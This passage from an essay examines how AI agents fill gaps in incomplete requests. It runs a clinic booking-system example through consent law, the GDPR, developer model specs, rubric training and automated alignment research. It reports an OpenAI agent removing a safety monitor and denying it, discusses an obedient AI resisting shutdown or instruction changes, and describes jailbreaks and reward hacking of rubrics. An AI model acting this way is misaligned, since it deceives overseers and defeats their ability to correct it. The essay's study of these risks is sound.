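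Doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment, and courts have had to decide how much a doctor must tell a patient who doesn't know what to ask. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. There was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she believed that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe disabilities.

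Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked about this risk. The court thought it unrealistic to expect questions from a patient who may not know there is anything to ask. It held that doctors must mention any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, along with any reasonable alternative treatment. The clinic owner would want her agent to have almost exactly this duty about backups.

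But in 2023 the same court let doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support their judgement. So patients have a right to choose, but only among the alternatives their doctor considers reasonable.

Shared decision-making goes further than consent. The doctor explains that there is a choice, describes the options and helps the patient work out what matters to them before they decide together. Many hospitals support this with decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites about one choice. A 2024 review for Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence, covered 209 trials. Patients who used decision aids knew more about their options and more often chose one that fitted their values.

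An international group of researchers has drawn up standards for these aids. The standards call for equal detail on the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and for figures framed both ways, such as the share of patients who survive and the share who die. To meet them, a leaflet about old patient notes would have to give the owner both advisers' figures, the 99% chance of a year without a leak and the 1% chance of a leak. One figure would still have to come first, but the people who set the standards would have no stake in her decision, and she could look up what they consider fair.

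### What doctors think patients want

Doctors who skip this conversation have to guess what the patient cares about. In *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a 2012 report for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn called the resulting mistakes "silent misdiagnosis". In their best-known figures, on breast cancer, doctors thought 71% of patients would name keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors thought 96% would name living as long as possible, but 59% did. None of the doctors expected patients to prioritize avoiding a prosthesis, but 33% of patients did.

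These numbers come from surveys that Clara Lee and colleagues published in 2010. They were choosing questions for a test of how well treatment decisions fit patients' goals, so they asked small groups of patients and clinicians which three goals mattered most. The 7% counts only women who put keeping their breast in their top three, so it leaves out any who cared a great deal about it but ranked three other goals higher. The clinicians also answered about patients in general, and a doctor who is wrong about the average patient might still judge an individual patient's priorities well. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that doctors misjudged patients' priorities, but weak evidence of the size of the error.

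Studies of other decisions have found similar results. In 2001 Devereaux and colleagues asked 61 patients and 63 physicians how many extra serious bleeds per 100 people treated they would accept in return for the strokes that the blood thinner warfarin prevents. Patients would accept about 17 on average and physicians about 10. Even people close to a patient often misjudge what the patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that the relatives and others who would decide for a patient too ill to speak predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

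The physicians presumably knew more about strokes than the patients did, but the two groups disagreed about how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, and medical training doesn't settle that. So if a human expert supplies the owner's missing requirements, the owner may get excellent encryption but a policy on old files that reflects what the expert would want. An AI that knew as much as the expert could make the same mistake.

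### Requirements that no client has to state

Someone who wants a loft conversion will probably tell the builder about the window but forget the fire doors. In most places, the building code fills part of this specification gap by requiring the fire doors anyway, and an inspector who doesn't work for the builder fills part of the verification gap by checking the result.

Codes are largely based on past failures, so they can miss new ones. In 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry condemned manufacturers that had misled their customers, but it also criticised the government's guidance on external walls. A client who relied on the code would have relied on that guidance.

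Negligence law is looser and holds professionals to the standard of a reasonably competent member of their profession, whatever the client did or didn't mention. For example, a surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient is not excused because nobody asked for it to be removed.

For the clinic's records, data-protection law supplies many of the missing requirements. If the clinic is in Britain, a version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data promptly after a failure, and regular testing of the security measures, so it covers several things the owner never thought of.

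| Matter | What the law settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Security must suit the risk, and for health notes that nearly always means encryption | Who holds the key |
| Backups | The clinic must be able to restore the notes and must test its safeguards regularly | Whether "regularly" means monthly or yearly |
| Staff access | Staff should see only the notes their work requires | Which notes a student on placement needs |
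| Old notes | The clinic may keep notes no longer than necessary | How long is necessary, above any legal minimum |
| A sixteen-year-old's notes | The patient can consent to treatment and is owed confidentiality | What a parent who books and pays learns about the visit |
| Double booking | Nothing | Everything, though common sense is enough |

Most of the value in the earlier worked example came from encryption, backup tests and access limits. If the law settled all three, the privacy-minded AI's system would rise from 50 points to 80 and the convenience-minded AI's from 30 to 90. Their losses would fall from 40 and 60 points to 10 and zero. If the owner decided on reflection that deleting old notes added 10 points for her instead of subtracting 10, the losses would be zero and 10. In this example, the law would remove most of the loss but do little to settle whether old notes should be deleted.

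It does change the form of that judgement. The convenience-minded AI kept everything for ever in case somebody wanted it later, which would be hard to defend under the GDPR. The owner would need to set a retention period and give a reason for it. She might keep the files longer because about 20 of these patients come back every year, but she would have to decide whether that reason was good enough.

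The owner can more easily find out whose values these rules reflect than whose values an AI reflects, because legislators debated the GDPR in public and regulators publish guidance for small businesses. Under Article 25, a system should not by default open personal data to an unlimited number of people. That legal duty falls mainly on whoever runs the system, which here is the owner. The owners of the apps that Red Access found online had this duty whether or not they knew about the privacy setting. Somebody who has read the law still has to build its requirement into the booking system.

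### What developers tell their models

Companies that make AI models can also supply requirements by training the models on a description of how they should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the current version of the company's description, dated 29 October 2026. It argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

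*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the clinic. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, which fails people in cases they did not foresee, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, raise what the user has overlooked and leave the decision to them. It adds that predicting what the user would eventually decide does not mean the user has already decided it.

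An agent that followed this guidance would tell the owner about the old files even if it were 90% sure she would keep them. But it would have to choose what information to give her, and her answer depended on that choice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The case of the two advisers is hard because both were honest and both left the decision to her.

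In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to presume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If a user's intent was unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. For longer jobs, the model and the user had to agree on a scope, which covered what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the model sets out a plan that includes a $4,000 limit and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights.

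Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice, so much of this advice probably still holds. The advice resembles the lawyers' duty to consult. But the traveller understands every line of the plan, while the clinic owner would need an explanation to understand a line about backup tests. The average reasonable person is no help with backup tests either, having never thought about them. The new version may do better here because one of its five values is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

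Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on the model's own judgement. It tells Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the person's deeper goals and to standards they would not think to mention. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer could cause long delays, it should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. The constitution also asks Claude to consider what an exemplary professional would do, and its listed standards include careful work even if no one will check it.

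That last standard addresses the verification gap, but the same gap makes it hard to enforce. *What should go in a model spec?*, an article from the research group Forethought, suggests asking whether two people who read the same document would agree on which behaviour complies with it. They would probably agree about a rule that health notes must be encrypted, but they might disagree about whether yearly backup tests count as careful work.

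One reason Anthropic prefers judgement to rules is that a rule might teach a model the wrong motive. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model trained on it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. An agent trained to ask about encryption on every job could likewise learn to ask questions to protect itself, and the owner would get a long form to sign. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which often contain knowledge or context that the model lacks. These could include how clinics usually arrange their backups.

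Microsoft's draft, by contrast, is mainly about control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI and to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This could help the owner notice an omission. In the AM-Bench experiments, agents finished their work and broke rules that nobody had told them about. An agent that stopped because it wasn't allowed to open the patients' notes would at least reveal that there was a question about who may open them, but it would stop only if it already had a rule against opening them.

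### From the model to the company

All three documents replace some of the model's own leanings with the company's decisions. This helps the owner in one respect, because she, a journalist or a regulator can read what the company decided. But she has no vote on it. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's constitution makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Microsoft is also consulting the public on its draft, but both companies decide what to do with the replies.

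The business that deploys the model can also limit what it volunteers. OpenAI ranks the business's instructions above the user's. In its example, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other shops' products unprompted, and OpenAI considers it correct for the model to obey. OpenAI also says that users may not know about such instructions. The clinic owner could read the whole Spec and still not know what a website-building company had told its agent to leave out. Anthropic tells Claude to share relevant information by default, but it too allows an operator's legitimate business reasons to outweigh this. A lawyer with a similar conflict of interest would usually need the client's informed consent to continue.

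The model still has to interpret the document. OpenAI once used a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, and warned that the results would depend on which model did the ranking, because the Spec is "inherently underspecified". The ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the text. So the company is in the owner's position too. It writes a request about millions of future tasks, leaves most of them unmentioned and can check only a few.

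Models don't always follow the parts that are clear, either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, with the developers' models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but OpenAI says its current ones do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

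### An AI that follows the law

Some legal scholars would prefer AI agents to take their limits from the law instead of from a company. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) define a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They argue that laws have advantages over moral principles as constraints because elected legislatures pass them, people can look them up, they are usually more precise, and courts can settle what they mean.

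This would solve the problem of the owner having legal duties she has never heard of. The agent would know about Article 32 and wouldn't need her to ask for security. An operator would also find it harder to switch this off with a hidden instruction, since the agent must refuse an order to break the law.

The agent would still need some judgement of its own to decide what the law requires. A legal duty to provide "appropriate" security, for example, doesn't specify a testing schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should read a statute by its words or by its purpose, and how it should resolve rules that trade consumers' interests against companies'. Developers would have to choose, and every agent built on the model would then apply the same choice. An agent could instead predict how a court would rule, but judges' published opinions are imperfect training material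 because they often omit part of the reasoning behind the decision. Legal requirements may also vary by jurisdiction, so an agent needs to know where the clinic is and perhaps where its patients live.

Perfect obedience could also cause trouble. People often resent strict enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Recent work that O'Keefe and colleagues cite considers what would happen if automatic monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, and rarely enforced rules began to affect people in ways legislators never intended. An agent that applied every provision strictly might build the physiotherapist a system fit for a hospital, with approval steps that her receptionist would soon work around.

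Lawyers and doctors must do more for their clients than obey the law. They have fiduciary duties, which require someone in a position of trust to act loyally and carefully for the person who relies on them. The workshop discussed extending these duties to AI. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet each of the conditions that courts and scholars have traditionally used to justify such duties. A duty of loyalty to the clinic owner would be hard to reconcile with instructions to keep quiet about a cheaper rival. Some participants suggested duties to more people, possibly including the public. That could help the owner's patients, who have the most to lose from a leak but don't help write the request. It would also require the agent to weigh the patients' interests against the owner's.

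Legal duties cannot settle matters that the law deliberately leaves to her. If eight and twenty years are both lawful, a law-following agent may choose either, but a loyal agent must ask her.

### A hired expert or a second AI

The owner could pay a security consultant to read her request before the agent starts work. In an hour, the consultant could point out that the request doesn't mention encryption, backups or access. An hour spent reviewing the finished code would help less, because the agent may have written more than anyone could read in that time. The owner can also check the consultant's references and qualifications, ask follow-up questions, and sue if the advice was negligent. These are advantages over an AI's assurance, though she would still judge the consultant largely by reputation.

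Consultants fall back on their own values for anything the conversation doesn't cover. Someone who works on data breaches every day will probably worry more about leaks than about a returning patient with no history on file. The studies of doctors suggest that the consultant should ask the owner which risk matters more to her before advising her, and that many experts won't.

Asking a physiotherapist who already runs an online booking system would be cheaper. She shares more of the owner's concerns and knows what receptionists complain about. But word of mouth mostly covers faults that people notice. If her backups have never worked, she may not know, and may sincerely recommend the system for years.

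She could also give her request to a second AI and ask it only to list what is missing. This takes little effort, and the list would tell her about requirements she would not learn of if the first AI silently filled them in with defaults. This also differs from asking the second AI to review the finished system, which it might accept because it looks normal. The medical models diagnosed better when someone else supplied the questions, which gives some reason for optimism.

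How much the second AI adds depends on whether it misses the same things. Suppose each AI overlooks backup tests in 30% of requests. If the two oversights are unrelated, both AIs miss the tests in 9% of requests. If both AIs learned from the same code, in which small websites don't test their backups, they could both miss the tests in close to 30% of requests. The owner can't tell which case applies from a list that doesn't mention backups.

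A long list causes a different problem. If the second AI finds 60 gaps, she will read perhaps ten, so their order matters as much as their content. The second AI would then decide, by its own priorities, which gaps she hears about, and she understands those priorities no better than the first AI's.

A checklist from a professional body might do better. In the Fitbit study, a fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. If physiotherapists' associations published 20 questions to settle before commissioning a booking system, any agent could work through them. The owner would know who wrote them and that other clinics had used them, and she could complain to the association if an important question was missing. The list would not cover anything peculiar to her clinic, such as the two patients with the same surname who both come on Thursdays.

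### Before a custom exists

A checklist can only include problems that somebody has already met. If the owner added an AI receptionist that answered the phone, read the notes and moved appointments by itself, she would find much less to copy. She would have to decide, for example, what it should tell a caller who claims to be a patient's husband. Confidentiality law would still apply, but her profession has little experience of how such a receptionist goes wrong.

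Courts can fill this kind of gap with the idea of reasonable care, but people tend to judge reasonableness by custom. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which jurors deciding negligence cases gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it cost or how well it worked. Language models showed the same bias. If few small clinics test their backups, an AI that judged reasonableness this way could conclude that a careful clinic doesn't need to test them either.

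Courts don't always accept common practice as an excuse. In 1932 an American appeals court heard the case of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may lag in adopting a new device. The ruling set a requirement that the industry had not set for itself, but it came after the barges had sunk.

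Insurers could act sooner, by refusing to cover a clinic whose AI receptionist lacked certain safeguards. They would need to know which safeguards work, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether insurers will be able to gather that data. Cyber insurance, which has had longer to develop, does not seem to have improved its customers' security much. Until someone has the data, a clinic owner who adopts such a system early will mostly get the safeguards that the developer and the model happened to include.

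## Does the problem undermine the case for AI with narrow aims?

Christiano's narrow AI would serve people's present, limited wishes. Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) proposes a similar aim for much more powerful systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that pursues goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning. Herd wants the first such systems to have one central goal, to do what the people in charge tell them.

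### The case for following instructions

Anyone building an AI to promote human values would have to specify those values precisely and make sure they stayed fixed as the AI learned. An AI that follows instructions only has to understand what people mean, and Herd thought the language models of 2024 already did so more than 90% of the time. The people instructing it could tell it to stop or to be honest, and could ask how it would interpret a command before giving one. If it obeyed even moderately well, they could use its help to find and correct faults in its alignment. This plan depends on AI taking months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, and Herd accepts that a sudden change would make it much less workable.

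Herd calls the behaviour "do what I mean and check" and compares it to that of a good employee. When asked to prepare reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. If told to increase sales of one product, they avoid a plan that would take customers from another. Even if they are sure the boss wants a holiday, they don't arrange one without asking.

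These examples work because the boss already cares about the other product and the holiday. The clinic owner meant nothing about backup tests, and Herd's AI learns only what people mean by what they say, not what they want. It doesn't try to be helpful in general, because Herd doesn't want to leave the meaning of "helpful" to the AI. The owner could tell the agent to check with her before doing anything consequential, but the agent would still have to judge which choices those were.

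In a 2025 follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd concedes four problems with the approach. Herd now considers it harder than before, but even more likely to be tried.

- An AI that cares most about its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. If it cares most about future instructions instead, it has a reason to resist being shut down. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down on command at the top, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.
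- The AI has to know who its principals are. People can also "jailbreak" current models, which means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its rules, so a stranger might be able to give it orders.
- Obedient AI in many hands would carry out foolish and malicious orders as well as good ones.
- Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. An AI that can reason about these competing goals and remember its conclusions may end up with priorities nobody chose.

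The clinic owner's problem is closest to the foolish orders, though her order is incomplete rather than foolish. One reader of the follow-up argued that an AI will also have to weigh the harm its work could do to other people, such as the clinic's patients, which it can't do without understanding and applying human values. Herd agreed that developers might mix such values with obedience, but expected them to keep obedience dominant.

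Herd offers instruction-following as a temporary arrangement, hoping that obedient AI will help people work out how to align later systems with human values. It only has to be good enough for that. Another critic doubted that telling an AI to be honest would make the people it answers to any wiser. If they ask whether an alignment method will work on a far more capable system, nobody can quickly test the answer. The AI may tell them what they want to hear, and may even believe it.

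### How far instructions constrain an AI

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) first set out the argument that an AI's own dispositions matter little when people are giving it orders. If a task has a correct answer that people can check, the AI can only provide it or fail to. A chief executive sees a tiny fraction of what employees do and still directs the company. Even in an AI company that was otherwise fully automated, people would probably decide how much computing power to devote to safety.

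They reply that people who assign tasks "often lack fully specified goals" and discover what they want as they go. For example, someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak views about the candidates and how to think the question through. That person would be happy with many different answers, so the instruction does little to determine which one the AI gives.

Competition between AI companies may not settle such choices either. MacAskill and Davidson point out that market pressure won't directly shape how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare. Similarly, few clinics need their backups in any given year, so few would notice or reward an AI that had tested them.

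MacAskill and Davidson argue from examples and don't measure anything. They make a good case that an AI's dispositions can still affect what it does when it follows instructions, but they don't show how often the result is harmful.

### What the raters cannot see

The people who train an AI can have the same gaps in knowledge as the people who use it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

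Suppose 100 clinic owners compare two booking systems that differ only in whether they encrypt the notes. If the owners can't see any difference, about half will prefer each system, and a model trained on their choices will learn nothing about encryption. But if the encrypted system adds a step to the login, perhaps 60 owners will prefer the other one. Training will then push the model away from encryption, even though no owner wanted unsafe notes. Asking 10,000 owners would only make the push more consistent. The next owner who doesn't mention encryption will get a default preferred by people who didn't know about it either.

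Developers can ask experts what a good answer requires. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for the 5,000 test conversations about health in HealthBench, typically about 11 for each. An answer gains points for desirable behaviour and loses them for undesirable behaviour. For the patient with the sore leg, a physician could write a criterion that gives points for asking about long journeys and contraception, which the patient would not think to mention.

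A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) tested how well AI judges pick the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 38.8% of the time without a rubric and 57.8% with one it had written. Human-written rubrics raised the judges' accuracy by about another 26 percentage points. The gain was similar across models, which could apply good criteria but often failed to think of them.

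That gap may not last. A few months later, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reported a method that raised one model's accuracy on the same test to 82.8% with AI-generated criteria, compared with 83.1% with human criteria. So AI can come close to human experts at specifying what matters, at least where people have already decided which answer is better.

Rubrics also need to fit the task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on one fixed list of general criteria worked less well than training on criteria written for each question, because the fixed list left out question-specific requirements and common ways of failing. Criteria were more accurate when they were written with the help of a reference answer, which stood in for expert guidance.

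### Training on an incomplete list

Training an AI on a rubric gives it an incentive to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with another model grading its answers against a rubric for each question. They measured the harm from a grader that misapplied the rubric separately from the harm from a rubric that left things out. The first is a trainer's version of the verification gap, and the second is a trainer's version of the specification gap.

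Better grading reduced the first kind of harm. With a weak grader, the medical model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, they rejected between 15% and 21%.

But the strong grader couldn't penalise faults that weren't in the rubric. The three judges preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

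Most of the rubrics' points, 90.2%, rewarded an answer for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are less lopsided, at 76.1%, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with them. The judges that worked without a rubric were also AI models, so their preferences aren't proof of quality, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a long list of criteria written by experts covers what matters.

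*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find the omissions before training starts, by simulating how a model would exploit a rubric and then repairing it. Other researchers update their criteria during training, but this can only address faults the model has already shown. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learns its criteria from what distinguishes expert writing from a model's. This could capture standards that experts follow but can't state, like the clinic owner's rule about who may read the notes. The method greatly improved the model's writing, though the learned criteria don't yet fully capture what makes the experts' work good.

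### When the experts disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most, in 30.0% of cases, about criteria on seeking context that a patient has left out. When the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the experts' guidance seems less consistent when a request is incomplete.

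Researchers can at least compare the factual criteria with medical guidelines. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients, did this for 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related set. Guidelines supported 881 of them, or 89%, and contradicted 28. An AI did the initial matching, and the researchers checked its work.

They can't check the number of points each criterion gets in the same way. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives some criteria more weight than others without explaining why. The relative weight of preventing strokes and avoiding bleeding, for example, is partly a value judgement, and patients and physicians in the warfarin study judged it differently. Similarly, security experts who train an agent to encrypt a clinic's notes could also teach it to put preventing leaks ahead of preserving returning patients'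 histories.

### When the task is AI safety research

The clinic owner could hire somebody who understands booking systems, but nobody has experience of making an AI safe when it is much more capable than people. Yet many AI companies mainly plan to have AI do this safety research, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Herd's plan also relies on AI to do it.

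The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against handing alignment research to an AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to handing over such research is that the client doesn't know what they need, what to ask or what is possible, however good the expert is.

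In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss decides to trust the answer. The inspection was accurate, but no one noticed that the answer might have nothing to do with what would happen. Wentworth expects most real mistakes to be subtler.

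People usually fix mistakes after seeing what went wrong, but Wentworth points out that this fails if the client can't tell that anything is wrong. The same problem makes training unreliable, because someone who can't distinguish expert reasoning from a confident imitation can't consistently reward the expert reasoning. A better interface could prevent some mistakes, but its designer would have to know which ones to prevent. Wentworth mainly advises people to learn more about alignment themselves. Even partial knowledge helps, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the error.

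Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth had not fully addressed the main reason for hope, that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. Developers could also train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible.

Kosoy cautioned that people who don't understand alignment can't test whether an AI that explains other subjects well also explains alignment well, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan. Kosoy thought outsourcing might achieve something if people moved one step at a time, spent a long time reflecting on the AI's proposals and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

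Wentworth doubts that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that this idea comes from thinking about problems such as equations and passwords, which belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost anything. Another essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, suggests that Wentworth's disagreements with Christiano come mainly from their different views on how easy checking is.

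Kosoy seems right about arguments that are written out for the reader. A person can follow a proof they could never have found. But a proposal for making an AI safe could be clear and correct at every step and still leave out a way for the AI to fail. To notice the omission, the reader would have to think of the failure themselves, which is closer to inventing an idea than to checking one.

### What AI researchers can already do

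*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on alignment problems that people already know how to measure. Automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For up to 48 hours, they proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

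For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of about 150. But starting the AI from a human idea didn't improve its results.

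So the AI didn't need its clients to tell it how to fix a fault, but somebody had to define and measure the fault. People had chosen three to five tests for each fault, and when the AI optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI would have nothing to work towards on a fault too new or rare for anyone to have built a test.

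Some alignment research is much harder to judge, and therefore harder to automate, as Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is consistently wrong in some way. One such task is combining all the evidence on whether a new AI is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

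Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that an AI is unsafe. Ten AI-written studies then find no sign of this, and each result is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds that the AI is safe become 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study. In that case, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the risk is about 33%. People who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident that the AI is safe, even though every study could be accurate.

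The problem can arise even if the AI doesn't want to mislead anyone, because training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they miss. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors, as they did with physicists' belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". But if people wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. They hope that people could divide the hard judgements into easier ones, or train AI on easier tasks and predict how it will do on the hard ones, but neither method is ready.

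### Is the dependence fatal?

People who think this dependence defeats plans for AI with narrow aims have to show that serious gaps remain after an AI has used the available evidence, asked questions and followed the law. They also have to show that an obedient AI would fill those gaps badly and that nobody could correct the result in time. The best evidence for this comes from cases like the safety assessment.

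They would also need to show that another plan does better. An AI with ambitious aims would rely on its own idea of what is good even on matters the principal had already decided. For example, it might exceed the clinic owner's budget if it thought better hosting was in her long-term interest. Incomplete requests weaken the claim that a narrow AI can manage without good values, but its principal can still stop it and change her instructions.

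Others think the dependence is limited, because an AI needs only ordinary judgement that nearly everyone shares. They have to show that well-informed people would mostly agree on how to fill the gaps, and that AI would reliably fill them that way. HealthBench gives them some support, since its physicians agreed in more than three quarters of cases. Most of those cases had only two graders, though, and a larger panel would have disagreed more often. Shared judgement also doesn't settle what to do with the clinic's old files. Even if this view is right, an AI needs more than obedience, because somebody has to train the shared judgement into it.

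The danger seems more likely to vary from task to task, depending on how much harm a mistake could do, whether people could undo it and whether anyone could check the work.

| Task | Harm from a mistake | Can people undo it? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the look of the clinic's website | Small | Yes | The owner |
| Protect the patients' notes | Large | Not after a leak | A security engineer |
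| Decide what to do with old files | Moderate or large | Not after deletion or a leak | Experts can check the facts but not the choice |
| Reduce a known fault in an AI model | Moderate | Usually, before release | Researchers with good tests |
| Judge whether a superhuman AI is safe to release | Possibly catastrophic | Perhaps not | Nobody, reliably |

This view fits the evidence best, but it is useful only if someone can tell in advance which kind of task they are handing over. The clinic owner can't, because she doesn't know that her request involves anything riskier than a calendar. If the agent decides which kind of task it is, she depends on its judgement again, though on a narrower question. The agents in UnderSpecBench were hardly more cautious when a mistake could spread.

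Experts could test whether newer agents do better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that an expert can judge easily but a novice can't, and building a booking system is a good example. Researchers could have clinic owners ask an agent to build one, then ask security engineers whether the agent had raised the choices that could do lasting harm with the owners. Good results would justify more trust in agents for work that some expert understands. They would be weaker evidence about safety research on superhuman AI, where no expert could check the answers.
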